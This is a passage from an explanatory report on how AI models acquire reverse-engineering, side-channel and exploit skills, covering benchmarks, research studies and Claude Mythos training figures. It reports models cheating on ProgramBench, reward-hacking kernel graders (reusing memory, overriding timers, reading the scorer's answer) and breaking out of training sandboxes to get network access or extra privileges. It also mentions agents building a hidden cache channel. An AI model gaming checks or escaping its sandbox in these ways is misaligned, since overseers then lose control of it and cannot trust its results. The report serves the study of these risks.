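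That last point comes from a second set of tests, which used OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agent software, with no cyber safeguards or budget limit. Each model had four attempts at every binary. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that completed all six tasks, and pass@4 is the share of binaries that at least one of the four attempts solved. Astra reached 88.0% pass@1 and 99.2% pass@4. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1% when a sentence in the prompt explained how the malware tasks would be graded. Without that sentence, its pass@1 was 76.3%, so part of the difficulty was understanding the grading criteria.

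Combining the results for the four programming languages gives the share of attempts that fully solved each kind of binary:

| Kind of program | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| File formats | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
| Network protocols | 94.5% | 89.8% | 94.1% |
| Simulated malware | 88.3% | 83.6% | 20.3% |
| Games | 68.4% | 53.5% | 12.5% |

All three models had nearly mastered the file-format task, the one closest to what Composer did. Current models can thus readily decode an unfamiliar format, even when it is private and its designers have tried to make it hard to recognise. The games differ in that their hidden features never appear in normal play, and the agent has to piece together conditions spread across several parts of the program.

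Sol's overall scores were 55.8% pass@1 and 68.7% pass@4. If every binary had been equally hard for it, Sol would have solved about 96% of them at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.442⁴). The actual figure was much lower because Sol repeatedly failed on the same binaries. Astra failed all four attempts on only two of the 262 binaries, so nearly all of its failures were on binaries that it solved on another attempt.

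However, pass@4 overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because users don't have the private grader that picks out the successful attempt. On 69 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and the tests did not require it to choose between them. Sometimes the choice would be easy, since a decoder that turns an archive into a readable document is probably correct. But a clean-up tool that leaves part of the malware behind may look as successful as one that removes it all.

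Sol did much better here than its 31.5% in the public tests. Few of its public runs ended in refusals, so the larger budget and OpenAI's own software probably explain much of the improvement. Sol's score also depends heavily on how long it is set to reason before acting. At the medium setting, its pass@1 was only 5.8%.

This qualifies a finding from Reveree, which scores eight stages of the work, from identifying the file to producing the flag. On the harder CTF tasks, successful and failed runs were equally likely to work out the relevant control flow, but 76% of the successful runs recognised the main algorithm, compared with 46% of the failed ones. Larger budgets and instructions to persist turned only 10–15% of failures into successes, and Benkraouda and colleagues concluded that the models lacked competence rather than resources. That may hold for the older models they tested, whose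 budget rose only from $3 to $5 per task. Sol's results show that a developer who tests a newer model on a small budget can badly underestimate it.

### Stripping and protection

A model's sensitivity to stripping roughly indicates how much it relies on names. In the public tests, stripping lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. It made no meaningful difference to Astra's score. The stronger models must rely more on the instructions themselves. Optimisation, a traditional obstacle for human analysts, barely affected any of the four stronger models.

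Protection was a much greater obstacle. SRE-Bench's protected programs stay encrypted on disk and decrypt their code when they start, or piece by piece as they run. They calculate the decryption key partly from measurements of their environment. If someone attaches an analysis tool, the key comes out wrong and the program fails with no indication of why.

With other build settings held constant, protection lowered Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six tasks, and Fable's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each point cost about 1.5 times as much as it did without protection. Much of the protection's effect therefore came from using up the attacker's budget. In the unrestricted tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 solved 53.9% of attempts on unprotected binaries and at least 50% on each type of protected binary. Companies can expect such protection to make analysis more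 expensive, but SRE-Bench gives them little reason to expect it to stop the strongest models.

The team also tried to protect the program with a notice asking AI agents not to reverse engineer it. Sol and Opus 4.8 recognised in one step that the notices had no effect on the program. In one version, the notice even helped an agent find the protected code.

### Does skill with source code carry over to binaries?

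Spence and colleagues conclude that success in source-code security does not necessarily translate into skill with binaries. They note that Sol and Fable 5.1 are strong at source-code security but completely solve fewer than a third of the binaries graded in public tests. However, percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, and a sufficiently hard test of source-code security would also produce low scores. SRE-Bench counts a binary as solved only if all six tasks succeed, and Sol completed 61.4% of the individual tasks in the same runs.

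Fable's results suggest the narrower conclusion that binary protections defeated it, rather than the lack of source code. It completed an average of 5.33 of six tasks when the binaries were optimised and stripped but unprotected. Ordinary source-code tests have nothing comparable to these protections.

The strongest models' scores do not support a sharp division between understanding binaries and exploiting known flaws either. ExploitGym tests whether a model can write an exploit, meaning working code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised control or access. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3% for Sol. Astra improved on Sol at both skills, though its lead is much larger on SRE-Bench. Two models are too few to show that the skills always rise together, but Astra's results show that one model can be very good at both.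 A low binary score in an older model is therefore weak evidence that the gap between the skills will last.

A more direct test would give a model the same program once as source code and once as a binary. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) did almost that in *Humans vs. Machines*. They gave nine models two small challenges through IDA Pro, a standard reverse engineering tool, then repeated the experiment with the original source code in place of the decompiler's output. For the three best models, the source code raised the average score, out of seven, by only 0.27 points on one challenge and 0.07 on the other. On small programs with a good decompiler, then, these models did almost as well from the binary as from the source code. The average over all nine models rose more, by 0.80 and 0.58 points, which suggests that weaker models depend more on readable code.

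### Comparison with human analysts

In that study, from October 2026, Doria and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with people. An earlier experiment had recorded 48 participants working on the same two challenges, a program with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. The researchers scored the models' written reports on the same seven points of understanding. Both the models and the participants could read the code but not run the program. For the human standard, the researchers took the ten people with the most points per minute on each challenge. Favouring speed could exclude slow but thorough analysts, but it probably excluded few of them, because the middle 28 participants scored much lower on average.

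The top ten averaged 6.7 points on the first challenge and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 and 6.0, and Kimi K3, a later model in the series on which Composer was built, averaged 6.6 and 6.2. With only five runs per model, a significance test could easily miss a real difference between the models and the humans.

Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which assumes that a model is at least one point worse than the humans unless its scores are good and consistent enough to reject that assumption. These three models passed the test on both challenges, while the other six failed on at least one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged only 2.2 and 3.2. The three successful models took about 11 minutes per challenge, while the top humans took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

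The result is impressive but narrow, because both programs are compact. Their source code was also public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out memorisation. The researchers' scoring guide and the human reports were never public, however, so the models are less likely to have memorised the expected answers.

Earlier in the year, another comparison had favoured people. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 challenges built from 48 standard encryption algorithms. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, scored 64 points out of 100, against 92 for a team of three experts. The experts worked only on the 48 hardest variants, with internet access and two hours for each. GPT-5.4's score was an average over all the variants, counting the best of three attempts, each limited to 30 steps. The gap may understate the experts' advantage because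 they faced harder variants and only the model's best attempts counted, but it may also overstate it because of the model's step limit. CREBench also shows how hard it is to tell whether a test is new to a model. Chen and colleagues say that they rewrote all 48 algorithms by hand to reduce contamination, whereas Spence and colleagues describe 39 of the programs as slight modifications of open-source projects.

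The successful models in the October study read the program differently from the human analysts. People mostly moved from a function to one that it calls, and often returned to code they had already read. The models jumped between unconnected functions and rarely reread code, a strategy that Doria and colleagues call greedy fetching. On the first challenge, 82% of the moves in a typical run by one of the three models were between functions with no direct connection, compared with 7% for a typical person. Only 8% of the model's views were of functions it had already seen, compared with 86% of the person's. Both eventually read nearly the whole program. The models also never used the tools for renaming variables or adding notes, presumably because they could keep everything they had read in their context.

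Greedy fetching works only while the program fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues measured the length of the decompiled code from 4,000 Windows and Linux binaries. For models that can take in a million tokens or more, the code was too long in 1.9% of the binaries that come with Linux and 39.1% of Windows applications. Raw machine instructions, written out as text, take about twice as much space. They measured only whether the text fits, and a model may lose track of a program well before its context window is full. Models can also adapt how much they read. When the three best models received source code instead of decompiled code, they read far fewer functions and understood the programs just as well.

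### When decompiling is the forbidden shortcut

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) treats decompiling a program as cheating, whereas on SRE-Bench it is part of the task. A model is given one of 200 binaries compiled from public software, along with its documentation, and asked to write a new program that behaves in the same way. It may run the binary as often as it likes and study the output, but it may not decompile it, look up the source code, or submit a wrapper program that just calls the original. These rules make sense because ProgramBench is meant to measure software design, and a model that recovered the original code would have little left to design.

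Yang and colleagues at first tried to detect violations after each run. They allowed internet access, told the models what was forbidden, and had nine AI judges from three companies read the record of each run. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. Most violations involved finding the source code. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks.

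In one disputed run, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries that a package manager had saved on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, while the other four considered it legitimate because the model had not read the source of the program itself. Composer's decompilation of a Java library raises much the same question. A reported cheating rate can therefore change substantially with how cheating is defined, even when everyone agrees on what the model did.

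Because detection was unreliable, Yang and colleagues turned to prevention. They cut off internet access and set file permissions that let the model run the binary but not read it, so it could not use a decompiler. They also deleted any copies of the original binary before testing a submission, so that a wrapper could not call it. The instructions still warn that an automated judge will detect shortcuts and that the record will go on an online "wall of shame". *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026) reprints this warning in its instructions to models.

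Yang and colleagues had trouble with leftover files as well. In early versions, an agent compiled the program and then deleted the source code from the same environment. Even with explicit reminders, the agent often left behind caches and other build files, which the models being tested found. The team now compiles the program in one environment and copies the finished binary into a fresh one. A similar precaution would probably have kept the type checker's cache away from Composer, though not necessarily the Java bytecode.

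### What finished models cannot reveal

All these benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show which part of training produced the skill. Astra at medium effort solved 72.2% of SRE-Bench attempts using about 34,000 output tokens per attempt, while Sol at maximum effort solved 55.8% using about 242,000. Astra's advantage could come from reinforcement learning on ordinary programming, practice on security tasks, or a stronger starting model. Buyers and regulators can use the scores without knowing the cause, but anyone trying to predict whether the next coding model will acquire the same skill by accident needs to know it.

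The scores also don't measure the ability to carry out an attack. Spence and colleagues left exploit writing out of SRE-Bench to avoid mixing two skills, and in their malware tasks the agent has to clean up an infection. An attacker who understands a binary still has to find a flaw in it and write a working exploit. Experiments with Windows patches test those steps more directly.

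## Experiments with side channels

In reverse-engineering benchmarks, a model studies a file, whereas a side-channel attack requires measurements of a running system, such as a phone or an encryption chip. Researchers have recently had language models direct this kind of work, often successfully. There is good evidence that a model can direct a side-channel analysis when people set the goal and supply tools and reference material. There is much less evidence that a model can devise and carry out an attack by itself, and almost none that ordinary coding training teaches models to attempt one.

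### Inferring what someone does on a phone

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, built SCAgent, a system that looks for side channels in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. They assume that an attacker has persuaded someone to install an ordinary app, such as an audio player, that runs in the background and asks for no special permissions. iOS stops this app from reading other apps' data, but all the apps share the same processor, memory and storage. The attacker uses the state of these shared resources to try to infer which app or website the person is using.

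SCAgent first searches popular apps for actions that would reveal something private if spied on. An agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro operated the Android versions of the apps, because few good agents exist for iPhones. It examined 1,433 actions, and the researchers selected 18 for testing, including turning on pregnancy tracking in the health app Flo.

The system then searches for leaks by having Gemini read documentation and earlier research and propose ten possible signals at a time. A second prompt has Gemini check whether the documentation supports each proposal and whether a background app could take the measurement. The system also records a small sample and keeps the signal only if it identifies events at least twice as often as chance. This threshold is low, since with 100 websites it means being right 2% of the time. Of Gemini's 80 proposals, 39 passed, 30 carried too little information,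 ten needed access that iOS denies to such an app, and one was a duplicate. At the reported rates, the search took about an hour and cost $1.76 in model fees.

The figure of 39 overstates how varied Gemini's findings were. Eleven of the channels are counters from a single set of memory statistics, and the published list includes one speech-related channel twice. The three new channels that worked best for both apps and websites came from the graphics processor, the neural engine (circuitry for running AI models) and the file system, which the researchers had listed in their prompt as places to consider. Xu and colleagues say they needed a structured prompt because an unconstrained model often proposes interfaces that do not exist or that an ordinary app cannot use.

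In the last stage, Gemini chooses which channels to combine, and statistical software does the rest. It condenses each recording to 250 numbers, and TabPFN, a model for classifying rows in tables, compares these with labelled examples. Results from a 2023 study of iOS side channels help to separate the two contributions:

| Channels | Classifier | Apps identified | Websites identified |
|---|---|---|---|
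| From the 2023 study | From the 2023 study | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| From the 2023 study | TabPFN | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| New ones only | TabPFN | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| New and known | TabPFN | 98.1% | 96.7% |

For apps, the better classifier added 3.7 points and Gemini's channels added only another 0.3. For websites, the classifier made no difference and the channels added 3.1 points. On their own, the new channels did slightly worse than those researchers had already found. But Gemini found this nearly equivalent set quickly and cheaply, which would matter if Apple closed the known channels.

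Xu and colleagues tested the attack on their own phones, and every visit was to one of 100 known websites. Real users also visit other sites, which would make identification harder. Still, the attack identified 96.5% of website visits on the recent iOS 26.4.2, and an app that could carry it out passed Apple's App Store review. The researchers never listed the app, and they reported the channels to Apple in January 2026. In their tests, adding random noise to the readings cut website identification to nearly 30%, but noise also somewhat impairs legitimate apps that need accurate readings.

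### Measuring the power a chip draws

The phone experiment recovers a person's activity. Other studies look at recovering encryption keys from a chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the data the chip processes. In one standard method, the analyst guesses part of the key, predicts how the power should vary over many encryptions if the guess is right, and calculates the correlation (r, from −1 to 1) between the prediction and the recordings. With enough recordings, the correct guess should correlate more strongly than the wrong ones.

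In *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, Waligóra (2025) let GPT-4 write and run code on physical hardware, where it carried out power and timing attacks semi-autonomously. *SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since automated a whole assessment. From one plain-language instruction, its agent tests a device under ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for side-channel testing. The agent covers timing and two kinds of power analysis, and reports a verdict, the relevant clause of the standard and numerical evidence for each test.

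The agent uses 155 expert documents and specialised analysis tools. On 13 datasets from smart cards and other chips, it succeeded in 87.7% to 94.6% of assessments, depending on which of three language models ran it. An assessment took 253 seconds on average. A plain agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 0%.

Swapping the language model thus changed the score by seven points, while removing the specialised framework reduced it to zero. Most of the expertise seems to be in the documents and tools, while the model chooses among them and interprets the results. However, the zero may understate the plain agent's ability. A complete report has to cite the standard correctly, so an agent could analyse the measurements well and still fail.

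*Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent attacking a harder target, an "unrolled" chip running AES. AES is a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Many chips reuse one circuit for every round, but an unrolled chip has separate circuitry for each, so the rounds overlap in the power recording and obscure one another. The standard method reached a correlation of only about 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The agent then switched to a method that subtracts a baseline recording to cancel much of the noise, and the correlation rose to 0.318.

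As a rule of thumb, the number of recordings an analyst needs is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.11 to 0.318 would therefore cut that number by a factor of about eight (0.318²/0.11²). Gurram and colleagues report correlations for the 16 bytes that the cipher processes, and recovering a key would take a further step.

They credit the agent with the change of method. If it devised the second method itself, this is the best evidence in these studies of a model contributing an idea. If the method was already among its tools or instructions, a fixed script that tried both methods in turn would have worked as well. Comparing the agent with such a script would show how much of the result came from the model's judgement and how much from the arithmetic.

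### Known attacks on processors

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of outside help more directly. They asked three models to write working demonstrations of two published attacks. One, first shown in 2006, times accesses to a shared processor cache. The other is Spectre, disclosed in 2018, which exploits work that a processor begins before it is clear whether the work is needed.

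Each model had ten tries at each attack. Without expert reference material, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre demonstration twice, and every other attempt by any model failed. With the full system, the models succeeded in 60% to 90% of attempts at Spectre and 70% to 80% at the cache attack on the same machine. The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested Qwen3-Coder on Spectre with a different processor:

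| Expert documents | Specialised hardware tools | Separate agent to check the work | Successes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |

Ten runs are too few to distinguish five successes from seven, but the documents and the hardware tools both clearly helped. The documents nearly supplied the answer. Dipta and colleagues generated them by comparing the models' failed attempts with correct implementations, and an expert revised some of them. Without the documents, the single agent often attributed its failures to noise or the processor's protections and stopped too early, wrongly reporting success.

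These results describe models released between May 2024 and July 2025. Later models are much better at reverse engineering, as GPT-6 Astra's lead on SRE-Bench shows, so they may also need much less help with processor attacks. The earlier models' failures without help are therefore poor evidence of what later models can do.

### Automated discovery without a language model

Software could find new side channels before language models were used for this. *ExfilState* (2025), from the German research centre CISPA, describes a system that uses fuzzing (running many automatically generated inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour) to look for sequences of processor instructions whose visible results depend on what is in the cache. An attacker can exploit these leaks without measuring time, as in the old attack on Tenex passwords.

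The researchers ran the system on 160 devices with 37 processor designs, including phones, laptops and cloud servers. They found five undocumented side channels, two of which were reliable and widespread. They used these discoveries to recover an AES key and to build a defence that makes a program abandon a sensitive calculation when its data leave the cache.

*ExfilState*'s count of five is much smaller than SCAgent's 39, but the two counts measure different things. SCAgent found new ways for an iPhone app to observe shared resources, many of them closely related. *ExfilState* found undocumented behaviour in the processors themselves and used it to recover a key, which is stronger evidence of a serious weakness. Unlike this kind of fuzzer, a language model can read documentation and recognise that an entry in a pregnancy tracker is private. Language models therefore automate parts of the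 work that used to need a person, but attackers could already automate the search without them.

### Answers left in graphics memory

In all these experiments, people asked for side-channel analysis. The closest to an unprompted case comes from tasks in which a model writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A scoring program can check a kernel's output against a reference answer and measure its running time, so kernels suit training with a verifiable reward.

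Some kernels passed the correctness check without computing anything. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains a widely used set of kernel tasks, lists this among the common forms of reward hacking. Suppose the reference code has just written the right answer, the numbers 3, 7 and 5, to graphics memory. If the candidate kernel is given the same memory for its output and writes nothing there, the checker still finds 3, 7 and 5 and marks the kernel correct and extremely fast.

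METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes removing one suspiciously fast result that probably arose this way. The model may have done this by accident, because fast code often requests memory without clearing it first. METR's software made up to 300 attempts at each problem, which gave a rare accident many chances to occur. It then kept the fastest attempt that passed, which would favor such an accident.

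A similar flaw affected results from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that had announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside reader found that some of the kernels had bypassed the correctness check. Sakana apologized and blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Both Sakana and METR were using already trained models to search for fast kernels, so neither case shows what a model learned in training.

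Reports from actual reinforcement learning describe related tricks. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the model moved work to where the scoring program's clock did not record it, and returned a stored output when an input appeared to repeat. The tricks in *Kevin* (2025) were cruder and included copying the reference code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that the model defined but never ran. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions for reward hacking. Of all submissions, 1.6% replayed stored outputs and 3.3% overrode the timing functions.

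The memory cases resemble a side channel in that one program leaves a trace in a shared resource and another uses it. But the trace is the complete answer, so the second program has nothing to infer, and these cases are closer to Composer's cache file than to a cache-timing attack. The timing tricks are even less like side channels, because a timing attack measures time to learn a secret, whereas these kernels falsify a measurement to look fast.

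METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case that required more understanding. OpenAI's o3 wrote a kernel that searched the running scoring program for the answer that program had already calculated, then returned it. A comment in the code described this as a shortcut. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This is good evidence of a propensity to look for answers inside a running program, though o3 still read the answer directly rather than deducing it from a signal.

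### Unprompted side-channel attacks

No developer has published a case in which a model, while training on an ordinary programming task, recovered hidden information by measuring time, power or the state of a processor cache. In the closest report about frontier models, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes agents communicating through cache timing without a network or shared files. Red teams attack systems to test them, so OpenAI may have asked the agents to look for such a route. Communicating through a side channel is also easier than spying through one, because the sender can make the signal as clear as the receiver needs.

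The July 2026 attack on HAWK is evidence of mathematical skill, which a side-channel attacker may also need, but not of skill at analysing physical measurements. HAWK was then a candidate for a quantum-resistant digital signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers working with Claude Mythos Preview found a mathematical flaw in the algorithm itself. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure and recovers a key for a reduced "challenge" version in under four hours on a 96-core server. The attack does not depend on how long a device takes to sign a message or how much power it draws.

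The lack of unprompted cases is only weak evidence that current models cannot carry out a side-channel attack. Training tasks rarely reward such an attack, because the scoring program's running time would have to depend on the secret, and even then a capable model could usually pass in an easier way. Researchers could test for the skill directly by removing the easier leaks, leaving a timing leak in the scoring program without telling the model, and comparing how often the same model exploits it before and after coding training.

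## Comparisons of training: where hacking skill comes from

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers because it was so good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into working exploits 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Opus 4.6. The team writes that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the capabilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

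One explanation is that hacking skill comes from general coding skill. Reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and trying again after a failure help a model both to repair programs and to break into them. Another is that the developer trained the model on security tasks and rewarded it for succeeding. A third is that the model got unplanned practice during training, by breaking the rules of its sandboxes to reach an answer and earning a reward for it. All three could have contributed to the same model's skill.

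The source of a model's hacking skill determines what a developer can do to limit it. If coding skill is enough, any company that improves its programming assistant also makes it better at hacking. If the skill depends on security training, a company can leave that training out. If models learn it by breaking out of sandboxes, securing the sandboxes better would help.

Anthropic's statement is consistent with some training on security tasks. A developer that mixed a few security exercises into a vast set of programming tasks could sincerely say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write browser exploits. The statement also doesn't cover practice that the developer didn't plan. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing models whose training differs in a known way.

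### Three Claude models

Anthropic has since provided something close to a natural experiment. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said it had intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes the slightly weaker claim that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks, and that any skill it shows "likely" comes from general improvement. The card compares both models with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in June.

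The main comparison uses Firefox 147. Each model receives 50 groups of crashes and a program that runs the browser's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer protections. It must pick a crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, five for each group. An attempt earned partial credit if the model gained control of a register, a small storage location inside the processor, which is a step short of running code of its own choosing. Two other tests measure related skills. The model must write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in ExploitBench, and carry out attacks with many dependent steps on simulated networks in CyScenarioBench.

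| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: at least partial control, of 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: full exploits, of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Firefox: full exploits as a share of attempts with at least partial control | 13% | 60% | 98% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, of 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

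If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, Opus 5 closed more than half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the Firefox test (109 of 199 exploits) without any deliberate security training. The third row shows that it improved at completing exploits. Opus 4.8 already gained partial control in most attempts but could seldom complete the exploit, while Opus 5 did so three times out of five.

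Chance can't explain the rise from 22 to 131 successes, but familiarity with the flaws might explain part of it. Mozilla had fixed them by April 2026, and Opus 5's knowledge extends to May, so the model may have seen the fixes or discussions of them during training. A model can also choose which crash to develop, so the 131 successes could come from a few flaws.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is less open to this objection, because the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software before it can exploit it. Opus 5 took complete control of the program on 4 of about 830 targets. Opus 4.8 never did, and its best result was one case of an intermediate grade. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Firefox results.

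Opus 5 may also have learned about security indirectly. Its training data included text generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up some of that model's habits without attempting a security task.

### What separates Opus 5 from Mythos 5

The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to explain by general coding skill. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, causing at least a crash on 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged the two similarly capable of attacking small company networks. On one simulated network, Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six. But Mythos 5 was clearly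 better at the multi-step attacks in CyScenarioBench and at writing exploits, with 13 complete takeovers on OSS-Fuzz to Opus 5's 4.

Security training would explain why Mythos 5 leads on these tests when Opus 5 matches it on many general ones. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards, does not confirm that Mythos 5 had any. In the sections on training data and cybersecurity, Anthropic does not say whether it trained the model on cyber tasks or avoided them. The company also has not said that it trained Mythos 5 differently from the two Opus models, although its statement about them could suggest that.

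Another possible explanation is model size. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but outsiders generally assume that the Mythos models are larger than the Opus models. Writing a browser exploit takes many steps, and one mistake ruins the result, so a larger model might do much better at it even after identical training. General benchmarks could easily miss such a difference. For example, Opus 5 solves nearly every task in the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, so Mythos 5 has almost no room to score higher.

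The Claude models are therefore good evidence that general improvement can produce a large gain in hacking skill, if Anthropic's description of the training is complete. It is unclear what produces the rest, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably differ in size, data and amount of reinforcement learning as well as in any security training.

### The argument for deliberate security training

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after Mythos Preview was announced, argues that the model was probably the first to be seriously trained on cyberattacks and on defending against them. Its author claims no inside information and describes the argument as highly speculative.

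The argument starts from Mythos Preview's scores, which rose enormously on cyber tests, substantially on programming tests and less on most others. Training a larger model on more text usually improves all skills modestly. A sharp rise in one skill usually means the developer built tasks for that skill and rewarded the model for completing them, as happened earlier with mathematics and programming competitions.

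Cyberattacks also suit this kind of training unusually well. Models have a nearly unlimited supply of free software to practise on, and checking with a program whether an attack worked is far easier than carrying one out. Anthropic already had sandboxes for training models on programming, and it could have turned the cyberattack tests it had built for safety assessments into training tasks. Ordinary coding skill is also part of this explanation, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attacks that sometimes succeed, and a model that already programs well will occasionally succeed.

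The essay doesn't address Anthropic's statement that it had not explicitly trained these abilities. If security training was as extensive as the essay supposes, that statement would be misleading. The essay is right that security training would have been practical and useful, but this doesn't show that it took place.

The argument from the pattern of scores has since become weaker, because Opus 5 scored 44 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, apparently without targeted training. An exploit succeeds only if every step does, so steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the final score. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%.

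The essay also predicts that if training tasks matter more than model size, other developers should be able to bring existing open models to a similar level within about a year, by roughly April 2027.

### How often Mythos Preview broke its training rules

The idea that the model learned from breaking out of sandboxes is based on figures Anthropic published on Mythos Preview's training. The company sampled several hundred thousand training attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 helped summarise them and score how concerning each one was, and researchers then reviewed the summaries and related records. The model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it skip the assigned work in about 0.05% of all attempts, and succeeded in about 0.01%.

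In about 0.2% of attempts, the model gave itself more access inside its environment after something had blocked it. This included getting from a restricted graphical interface to a command line, and recovering information that the task had deliberately hidden, much as Composer did with a leftover cache. Telling the model not to do this did not always work. In every case that Anthropic saw, the model used its extra access only to complete the task.

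These percentages look tiny, but a commentator outside Anthropic pointed out that they may stand for very large numbers. Extrapolating from public information about other models, the commentator estimated that Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning involved at least 100 million attempts, or 10^8. This gives:

- Successful network bypasses: 10^8 × 0.0001 = 10,000.
- Cases of gaining extra access: 10^8 × 0.002 = 200,000.

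A few hundred million attempts would instead give tens of thousands of successful bypasses. The commentator concluded that training had probably rewarded Mythos Preview for breaking its sandboxes tens of thousands of times, and that without this practice the model would have been noticeably worse at hacking when released. The commentator was about 70% confident in this account, and more confident that Anthropic was wrong to say it had not explicitly trained these abilities.

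The least certain number in the calculation is the total number of attempts in the run, which Anthropic has not published. If the run were a tenth the size, there would be a tenth as many bypasses. The calculation also assumes that the sampled attempts are typical of the whole run. Anthropic drew them from "much of" the training process, which could leave out a period when bypasses were especially common or rare. A rate of 0.01% in a sample of 300,000 is only about 30 successful bypasses, so mistakes by the summarising model could also shift the figure, though the commentator doubted that they would change it by more than a factor of two.

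The most important assumption is that the bypasses earned a reward. Anthropic describes them as a form of reward hacking, which suggests at least some did. It does not say how many passed, or whether it later withheld the reward or discarded what the model learned from them.

If the bypasses did earn a reward, they would have more influence than their small share of the attempts suggests, because rare successes on hard tasks count heavily in training. Under Composer 2's scoring, if one bypass passes and the other 63 attempts at a task fail, the bypass has as much influence as all the failures combined. If all 64 failed, the model would learn nothing from the task. Anthropic has not disclosed its scoring method.

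### Does breaking a sandbox teach a model to hack?

Several people who discussed the estimate doubted that the bypasses had taught the model much. Some thought its hacking skill needed no further explanation. They argued that computer security is poor in much of the world and that attacking it takes roughly the same skills as programming, so a model that programs very well will also attack well. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 supports this argument.

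Others distinguished a model's ability to carry out a trick from its propensity to use it. Rewarding a trick makes a model use it more often but doesn't necessarily make the model more skilled at it.

The variety of the bypasses therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic reports that the technique for reaching the internet matched one the model used in a separate safety test, which suggests that many successes may have been repetitions. The commentator accepted that there were probably few ways out of the sandbox but expected more variety in how the model gained extra access inside it. Developers tend to close a hole that works in many environments once they find it, so continued success would require new methods. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has not published a count of distinct methods.

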